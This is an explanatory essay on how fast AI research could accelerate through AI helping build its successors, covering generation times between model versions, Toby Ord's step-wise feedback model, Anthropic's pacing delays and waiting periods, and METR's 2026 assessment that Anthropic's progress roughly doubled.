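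People might also keep some tasks that AI could do. Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies may go on employing people in research because of regulation or slow adoption. For example, safety teams check whether a new model could cause harm, and a company or government might insist that people make the final decision. If that review took a month for every new model, running more copies would not shorten it.

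## How quickly can one model version follow another?

A month-long review would be one of several waits between model versions. The fastest forecasts assume these waits will shrink to weeks. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain trains a model with a new design in about three weeks, and its successor follows two months later. Real training runs for leading models take about three months, so the forecast depends on whether companies can shorten these runs or greatly improve models without them.

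### From an idea to a working model

A new version goes through five stages. Researchers look for better methods and test them on smaller models. The company then trains the new version, first in a long pretraining stage on vast amounts of text and then in post-training. Staff and outside auditors test the result, and the company deploys it, usually to its own employees before its customers.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described much the same sequence in November 2024. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*, he said pretraining alone could last months and use tens of thousands of chips. In 2026, Chan and colleagues wrote that training runs could take three months or more. Companies rarely publish how long post-training and testing take.

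| Stage | Duration | What more copies could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Continuous, alongside the other stages | Writing code and testing separate ideas | Experiments that depend on earlier results |
| Pretraining | About three months or more | Finding faster methods beforehand and fixing faults during the run | The run itself, whose steps must happen in order |
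| Post-training | Rarely published | Building practice tasks and marking answers | Long practice tasks and repeated updates to the weights |
| Testing | Rarely published | Running many tests at once | Outside audits and decisions by people |
| Deployment | Almost immediate inside the company | Very little | Preparations for public release |

If pretraining takes three months, each new version will take at least that long, even if a million copies finish everything else in a week. The copies can shorten the whole process substantially only if they make pretraining faster or unnecessary.

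Delays to public release matter much less, because a company can use a model for its own research before selling access to it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026, but such a delay need not slow the feedback loop.

### Why feedback comes in steps

Toby Ord's August 2026 analysis starts from these waits. He compares AI research to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. The sound takes time to travel back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. If the two are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second and most listeners hear a smooth rise, but in AI research a step can last months.

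The continuous growth equation used in most forecasts has no such steps, because it assumes that every improvement makes the copies more productive at once. Ord replaces it with an equation that counts trips round the loop:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

Here Aₙ is the AI's capability after n rounds, and f(Aₙ) is the gain it produces in the next round. If each round takes the same time, capability stays finite at every date, however large the gains are, because only a finite number of rounds have happened by then. In the continuous version, capability can reach infinity on a particular date.

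Ord then lets the generation time vary from round to round. If round n takes a time Tₙ, he proves, capability becomes infinite by a particular date only if both of these hold:

- **The rounds shorten fast enough.** The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … must be finite, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a limited time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
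- **The gains don't run out.** Capability must eventually pass every finite level. The gains needn't grow, and they can even shrink if they do so slowly enough.

Capability can remain finite on every date even if the generation time approaches zero. If the first round takes two years, the second takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, and so on, the first 83 rounds take about ten years. The total time grows without limit as rounds are added, so only a finite number of rounds can finish by any date.

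However large the gains from each round of improvement, capability can't become infinite in a finite time if the rounds shorten too slowly. In one of Ord's examples, capability grows far faster than exponentially with each round, but the time taken by round n shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, so capability never becomes infinite. In another, the gain from each round shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the time per round shrinks slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01. Capability then becomes infinite in a finite time, despite the much smaller gains.

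Doubling time can hide this difference, because it also falls when the gains grow but the rounds stay the same length:

doubling time = generation time ÷ log₂(capability after the round ÷ capability before it)

A one-second round that doubles capability has the same doubling time as a two-second round that quadruples it.

### A loop that stays at three months

A company that takes three months to produce each new model version produces four a year. If each version doubles capability, capability rises 16-fold in a year.

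Now suppose the number of doublings also doubles each round. The first round multiplies capability by 2, the next by 4, then by 16 and by 256. After a year, capability is about 33,000 times as high as at the start, and the doubling time has fallen from three months to about 11 days. Another year would multiply capability by a number with more than 70 digits. No real process could achieve that, but capability would still be finite.

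In Chan and colleagues' example, software improves continuously and becomes 512 times as good in 17 months. We can also modify the example so that software improves in steps, one version at a time. Suppose that the copies of each version work at a constant rate until the next version arrives, and that the next version includes all the improvements they find.

| Time between versions | Software quality after 12 months | Time until it is at least 512 times as good |
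|---|---|---|
| None (continuous improvement) | 13 times | 17 months |
| 1 month | 8 times | 22 months |
| 3 months | 5 times | 30 months |

Three-month steps nearly double the time needed, but progress still accelerates. The first version improves on the starting model by about 40%, and the tenth improves on the ninth about fivefold. The real delay would probably be longer, because developers choose many of a model's methods before pretraining starts and can't easily add discoveries made during the run. However, the example uses the same unrealistically high value for what extra researchers add (λ = 1.40). At a lower value, progress would accelerate more slowly, and waiting three months for a better workforce would matter less.

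### A loop that halves each round

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop of this kind in 1985. He imagined AI researchers who work on making computers faster, and who run on those computers. Each time computing speed doubles, the researchers think twice as fast and need only half as long to double it again. Ord uses two years for the first doubling:

| Round | Length | Time since the start | Computing speed |
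|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 times |
| 2 | 1 year | 3 years | 4 times |
| 3 | 6 months | 3 years 6 months | 8 times |
| 4 | 3 months | 3 years 9 months | 16 times |
| 5 | About 6 weeks | About 3 years 10½ months | 32 times |
| 10 | About 1.4 days | 1.4 days short of 4 years | 1,024 times |

The rounds last 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years in total, so computing speed would become infinite after four years. This would happen even if each round added only a fixed amount of speed, as long as the rounds kept halving in length.

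Chip makers couldn't design, manufacture and install new computers in 1.4 days. If no round can take less than three months, the first four rounds go as before, but the fifth also takes three months. After four years, computing speed is then 32 times as high instead of infinite. From there it doubles every three months, or grows 16-fold a year, which is far faster than the original pace of about 1.4-fold a year, but growth no longer accelerates.

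### Where growth might settle

Ord thinks something similar would probably happen in a real intelligence explosion. Each kind of AI improvement needs some minimum time, even if AI makes it much quicker than it is now. If each round also improves capability by a constant percentage, growth goes through four phases:

1. While people do the research, capability grows exponentially at today's pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and generation time falls. Growth accelerates.
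3. Generation time reaches its minimum. Capability grows exponentially again, but at a much higher rate.
4. Improvements start to run out, and capability levels off.

The constant percentage gain per round is an assumption, although Ord finds it quite plausible. If each round added a fixed amount instead, growth would become linear once the generation time stopped falling. If the percentage kept rising, the growth rate would keep rising too, even with rounds of constant length.

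Growth in the third phase depends heavily on the minimum generation time. If each version doubles capability, a new version every three months gives 16-fold growth a year, while one every three weeks gives more than 100,000-fold. Both are exponential, but only the second would be a fast take-off in the sense of weeks or months. Ruling out infinite growth therefore does little to settle whether AI could soon surpass every human researcher. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up, which fits ten years of progress into one, would be dangerous.

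It would also be hard to tell from early results which path a company was on. If its models improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, they might seem to be heading towards infinity under the continuous equation. But Ord shows that if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, capability would be finite on every date. He suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for post-training with automatically checked tasks.

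### Three ways to get better versions sooner

If a company finds pretraining methods that are four times as efficient, it can train an equally good model in a little over three weeks instead of three months. It can also keep the three-month run and get a better model, or split the gain by training for about six weeks with twice as much effective compute as before.

Suppose every round brings another fourfold gain, split the same way. The training runs take 3 months, 6 weeks, 3 weeks, 11 days and so on, and all of them together take less than six months. But software efficiency has recently tripled each year, and at that pace a fourfold gain takes about 15 months. To keep up with the runs, the copies would have to improve efficiency at five times the recent pace in the first round, ten times in the second and 20 times in the third.

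Forethought has studied whether the need to retrain each model from scratch would prevent an intelligence explosion. According to Ord, Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that each make their successors slightly faster to train and run, so the time between generations keeps falling. They didn't claim that this could go on forever, and Ord expects training time to reach a minimum. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, where training runs shorten whenever progress speeds up, retraining hardly changed the odds of an intelligence explosion. Forethought's work gives good reason to doubt that today's three months are a permanent limit, but it doesn't establish how short a useful training run could become. Faster training also doesn't shorten testing. If safety tests take a month, a company can't release new versions within a week of each other unless it tests several at once.

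Developers could also avoid long training runs by keeping the pretrained model and improving it repeatedly through post-training, as Chan and colleagues suggest. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain does this by repeatedly training its models on their own best results. The gains may shrink with each round if the model is too small or learned too little in pretraining. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far the method can go.

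The quickest option is to leave the weights alone and improve the software around the model, which gives it instructions, memory and tools. An agent can rewrite some of this software in seconds. If it finds a better way to divide up long tasks, other copies can use that method straight away. But Ord doubts that a fixed model could keep improving itself just by rewriting this software. It might make some gains, then run out of useful changes until it got better weights.

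A company could combine all three, for example by improving the tools daily, post-training a new version every few weeks and pretraining a new model several times a year. Very short generation times are already possible, but it is much less certain that the faster loops could produce superhuman AI without new pretraining.

### Three unreleased models in about three months

METR investigated Anthropic's research for 11 weeks in 2026 and published its findings in November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR gave these dates for the training runs of three unreleased models:

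- **Model 2:** completed in July
- **Model 3:** completed in August-September
- **Model 4:** completed in September-October

At least one company already produces a new model version roughly every five or six weeks, although each version may have taken much longer to make.

If a training run takes three months and a company starts a new one each month on a third of its chips, it completes a version every month. But a model completed in July can help with the whole of a run only if that run starts after July, and such a run can't finish before October. The interval between versions is therefore one month, while the generation time is at least three. If Model 4 took three months to train, its run started at about the time Model 2 was completed and before Model 3 was, so Model 3 could have contributed little to Model 4's initial design.

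The models may also be refinements of one pretrained model. Anthropic's public releases went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 by November. That numbering sounds like refinement, but companies can number their products however they like. Tech Trenches quotes Anthropic's October stock market prospectus, which describes the next pretraining run as producing "a new frontier base model". This suggests that Anthropic distinguishes new base models from the versions it builds on them. It is still unclear which kind Models 2 to 4 are, because the company removed much of METR's evidence from the public report.

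The new models seem to be real improvements. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that including the recent unreleased models raises the estimated pace of Anthropic's progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times its earlier rate. If versions arrive every five or six weeks at that pace, each one represents about ten weeks of progress at the old rate. That gain is useful but much smaller than the jumps between versions in the AI 2027 scenario. The three models are therefore good evidence that versions can follow one another quickly, but weak evidence that whole new generations can.

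### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits human values and intentions). Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January. He called six weeks "substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders can't check either the original date or the new one.

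Anthropic's six-week delay to one pretraining run will probably set AI capabilities back by much less than six weeks, because the rest of its research continues. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

During the six weeks, copies of existing models can keep looking for better algorithms, building practice tasks and running experiments. The training run can use what they find, so a model that starts training in January should be better than one started in November. The main loss is that Anthropic has to wait longer for the new model's help with research. If that help would make progress 5% to 7% faster, going without it for 42 days would set research back two to three days. This simple calculation shows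 how a long delay to one run can have such a small effect, though the AI Futures Project got its result a different way.

A short delay that applies to every version could matter more than a longer one that happens only once. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei wants the law to require all leading companies to wait 60 to 90 days. Both rules directly lengthen each cycle of improvement, because a finished model can't start improving its successors at once.

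Using the AI Futures Project's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay the arrival of superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland estimated that a 14-day wait throughout a take-off would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. He expected a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. Both sets of estimates come from the same project's modelling, so they are not independent.

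In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) criticised the 14-day rule as far too weak. He assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement took off. If progress stopped during each wait, six waits would add 84 days. Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days is less than half that because, in their analysis, research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

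These forecasts therefore depend on new versions being fairly small improvements. If older copies couldn't come close to matching the model that Anthropic planned to start training in November, everything that relied on that model could arrive nearly six weeks later. A company that made progress mostly through occasional large jumps would also lose far more from each waiting period than one that released a slightly better model every few weeks.

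## What company records and surveys show so far

How much progress a company loses to a delay depends on how much its newest models speed up its research. Outsiders could only guess at that speedup for a long time, but in late 2026 they got a better estimate for one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the gain probably came from AI.

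### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's team worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team's size at about two and a half full-time people. The team held around 15 interviews with staff and saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and headcount, internal surveys, and historical data on how efficient Anthropic's training methods had become.

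In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, but accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check.

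METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. Anyone who relies on METR's conclusions is mostly relying on METR's judgement, though none of this suggests that the conclusions are wrong.

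### A steeper line of test scores

The main evidence that Anthropic let METR publish is scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers only statistical error. When METR changed the details of the analysis, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's tests are also becoming too easy for its models, which makes recent gains harder to measure.

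The estimate also depends on the baseline. When METR included models from all developers, it found a speed-up of only 1.4. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's models had been improving unusually slowly before October 2025, so part of their speed-up was catching up. Another is that Anthropic's rivals tune their models more closely to the tests.

Toby Ord also arrived at about 1.4, by a different method. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, reports his point that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Without that jump, the line is less steep. Rodriguez adds that Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

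*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread by a pseudonymous blogger, raises the more awkward objection that Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training that OpenAI got a year earlier. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem step by step before answering. Nobody credited AI agents with that speed-up, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a very similar one in late 2025.

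An Epoch AI analysis from April 2026 makes this objection more plausible. It found that progress had sped up on three of its four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. If reasoning models also explain Anthropic's trend line, the speed-up came from a single change in training method and might not happen again. But the objection is based on public scores, while METR also saw internal records, which it says made it take the doubling more seriously.

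### How much of the gain came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the pace has risen to only 1.4 times the old one, AI makes progress about 1.3 times as fast.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic is using more computing power, but it was already adding more each year before October 2025. Other causes are harder to exclude, and METR thinks they probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Rodriguez says that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it but couldn't explain why it has lasted. Claude also became able to program by itself for hours at about the time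 the acceleration began, which fits the idea that AI contributed to it.

Timing is weak evidence here. Better reasoning training would also have made Claude a better programmer, so it could have produced both the higher scores and the more useful agents. The 80% estimate depends on material that Anthropic removed, so outsiders can't tell how well METR separated the two.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people. It can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". One researcher said the company had found very promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which ones worked. A person still had to come up with the ideas or at least recognise the good results.

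### Eight times as much code

Companies' own records show changes much larger than a doubling. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day into the company's software as they did from 2021 to 2024. But code is only one input to research, so a company that writes eight times as much code may not learn eight times as much.

Suppose researchers spend half their time programming and half deciding what to try and interpreting the results, and every finding needs the same amount of each. If AI makes programming instant, they can produce only twice as many findings, because the other half of the work takes as long as before. Those findings need only twice as much code. So if the code really has grown eightfold, researchers must be using more of it for each finding. They might test more ideas, build tools they would once have done without, or write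 longer programs than they need.

METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) argues that, even so, an eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and that standard economic models apply. The result depends on how easily code can replace other research work. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, for example, eight times as much code would make researchers 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times as productive if programming used to take half their time, and twice as productive if it took a third. Some of his METR colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. One commenter on LessWrong said that easier coding let them test more product ideas, but that they found good ones about as often as before.

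The share of work that AI can do from start to finish is a better measure of automation. Rodriguez reports that Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research work this way early in 2026 and about a quarter by August, with people supervising. If AI did a quarter of the work and people did the rest at their usual speed, the company would get a third more done, since 1 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.33. Any gain beyond that would have to come almost entirely from AI helping people with the other three quarters.

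The Indian Express reports that OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards a model that can advance research on deep learning and alignment by March 2028. This is the company's description of its own goal and doesn't measure how much faster research is going.

### What researchers say about their own productivity

The highest figures come from self-reports. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had reported about half that.

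Such questions are hard to answer because people have to imagine doing the same job without a tool they use all day. In its May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions, among other problems, and noted that its own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers.

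METR had the same difficulty in its own survey, also published in May 2026. METR (2026) asked participants separately how much faster AI made their work and how much more valuable it made the results.

| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| How much faster is your work with AI? | 3 times |
| How much more valuable is it? | 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording |
| How much more valuable was it in March 2025? | 1.3 times |
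| How much more valuable is it in March 2026? | 2 times |
| How much more valuable will it be in March 2027? | 2.5 times |

We should expect the gap between speed and value if AI helps most with tasks that matter less. A researcher might use it to draw twenty charts instead of two, and finish each one much sooner, but learn little from the extra eighteen. When asked about productivity, people could be thinking of how many charts they made or of how much they learned. It is unclear which of these Anthropic's staff had in mind when they said 12.

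An experiment would avoid this problem by timing developers on some tasks with AI and on others without it. METR has run such an experiment, but in February it reported that its newer data was very weak evidence (METR, 2026). Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment would underestimate the gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. It still thought that AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025.

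Some outside estimates from earlier in 2026 were much lower than those of Anthropic's staff. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay written before Anthropic announced Mythos, estimated that AI made research engineering 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year. Better models since then could explain part of the gap between 1.6 and 12, but probably not all.

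### How much help it takes to double the pace

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra asked how much AI would have to help researchers for overall progress to double. Cotra is a METR researcher who did not work on the Anthropic assessment or see the full version.

Progress comes from both better software and more training compute. If each used to account for half, and growth in computing power hasn't sped up, software has to contribute three times as much for total progress to double. If software used to account for two thirds, it has to contribute 2.5 times as much. Cotra settles on 2 to 3 times, allowing for uncertainty about the doubling and about AI's share of it.

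Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and experiment compute contribute equally to software progress, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. The speed of progress then rises with the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. She raises the labour estimate to about 10 times, because a year of faster progress has already used up some of the easier ideas.

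A tenfold gain of this kind is worth more than ten times as many staff. Cotra compares it to a bubble in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. She thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved this speed-up however many people it hired.

Her figure is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, which is encouraging, but the agreement depends on her assumptions. If computing power had two thirds of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, software progress would rise only with the cube root of labour. Researchers would then need 8 to 27 times as much labour, even before adjusting for ideas becoming harder to find.

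The same reasoning makes some sceptical estimates hard to defend. If labour and experiment compute had equal weight and an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labour could more than double research effort, so software progress could not become 2.5 to 3 times as fast without more chips for experiments. An elasticity of zero, close to Whitfill and Wu's lowest estimate, would rule out any gain from AI labour. However, METR excluded faster growth only in training compute, so low elasticities could still be right if Anthropic also moved a much larger share of its chips to experiments during the year.

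### Longer tasks and new discoveries

METR's time horizon, the length of task that models can complete half the time, provides a separate record of progress. Anthropic gives these points for its own models:

| Date | Model | Length of software task, measured by the time people take |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Claude Opus 3 | About 4 minutes |
| A year later | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | About 1.5 hours |
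| A year after that | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |

The length grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second, so these three models show no acceleration. Growth in the second year was close to METR's longer trend of a doubling every 131 days, or about sevenfold a year. But there are only three data points, and the last came only a few months after Anthropic's index scores began to rise faster.

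If the horizon keeps doubling every 131 days from 12 hours in March 2026, it would reach 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, in early 2028. If it doubled in half that time, it would get there in early 2027. Even the later date is much sooner than many people recently expected. METR wrote in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study of forecasts about automated research, that agents might match people on challenging projects of that kind "in under a decade".

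Both the time horizon and the index measure well-specified tasks, mostly ones that a computer can grade, so they might exaggerate progress on research that is hard to grade. They can also understate progress. METR notes that AI's scores on mathematics tests haven't risen much faster than before, although AI has begun to solve some of the most famous open problems in the field.

In an August 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked at public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate. These records avoid one weakness of benchmarks, because nobody designs a discovery to suit a model. But a rise in proofs or in security flaws found would mainly show that people can use AI to find things. Only the record for algorithms bears directly on whether AI is helping to build better AI, and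 companies keep many of their best algorithms secret.

### Anthropic crosses its own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. It requires extra precautions once the company's models are improving at twice the fastest pace they sustained without much help from AI, if AI is plausibly the reason for the speedup. The precautions include stronger protection against theft of the weights and closer monitoring of AI inside the company.

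In August 2026, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR found that the company's private numbers gave a factor of 1.97. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

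The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these measurements, so nobody could have used the index to tell which day Anthropic reached the threshold. Around the time of METR's report, the company said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said in a later filing that it had met it, based on its current pace and what it expected from its next models.

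### How far a doubled pace is from a take-off in weeks

At twice the old pace, a year's progress takes six months. Anthropic would have to speed up another sixfold to fit it into one month, or 26-fold to fit it into a week. A doubling could be the start of such a rise or a one-time increase.

The table compares three ways the pace might change after the first year of doubled progress, which ended in October 2026. The pace is assumed to rise in steps to keep the arithmetic simple.

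| What happens to the pace | A year's progress in a month or less | A year's progress in a week or less |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at twice the old pace | Never | Never |
| It doubles once a year | From October 2028 | From October 2030 |
| It doubles after every two years' worth of progress | From July 2027 | From September 2027 |

In the last row, the periods between doublings last a year, six months, three months, six weeks and so on. They add up to two years, so the pace would become infinite in October 2027. Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation, which relies on similar compounding, leads to superintelligence within a year.

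This path assumes that each doubling of the pace takes no more progress than the last, although improvements usually get harder to find. It is also based on only one doubling so far. By August 2027, the pace would have to double every few weeks, which would leave no time for a three-month training run between doublings.

METR looked for obstacles and saw no evidence that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress within 12 months. This may be its most useful finding for judging the arguments about experiments and data. It is also among the hardest to check, because Anthropic removed the details, and METR says its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. The finding also doesn't rule out obstacles to a tenfold speed-up, which would use up data and ideas much faster.

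The result is close to what the AI 2027 scenario describes for January 2027, when OpenBrain's research multiplier of 3 roughly doubles overall progress. Zvi Mowshowitz therefore considers Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. But sceptics reject the scenario's next stage, in which the multiplier rises from 3 to 50 in eight months, and a match with the first steps is little evidence that the later ones will follow.

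METR's result is evidence against the claim that AI had not sped up progress at all. Naam saw no sign of an acceleration in September, and METR's own team had thought diminishing returns would make a large one surprising. The result is weaker evidence against Naam's claim that the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself, since AI could double the pace once and then add little more.

Self-reports from Anthropic's staff roughly indicate how close the loop might be to sustaining itself. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold is a productivity gain of about 15% for each point on the capability index, which compounds to a doubling after about five points. The loop would meet that threshold if the internal model that doubled the staff's estimate from about 6 to 12 scored no more than five points above Mythos 5. But this assumes the staff's answers are accurate, and a modest exaggeration in the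 second poll would be enough to change the result.

Several researchers have changed their forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. According to Rodriguez, Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong and that the report made him think superintelligence within one to two years was much more likely. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, now gives about a one in three chance that companies will build superintelligence within a year. These forecasts are reactions to the same report, so they aren't independent evidence that it is right.

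New index scores should soon help show whether the pace of progress has doubled again. If it stays where it was in October 2026, Anthropic's models will improve as much by April 2027 as they used to in a year, or twice that if the pace has already doubled again. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, but Anthropic's redactions kept it from publishing more detailed estimates.
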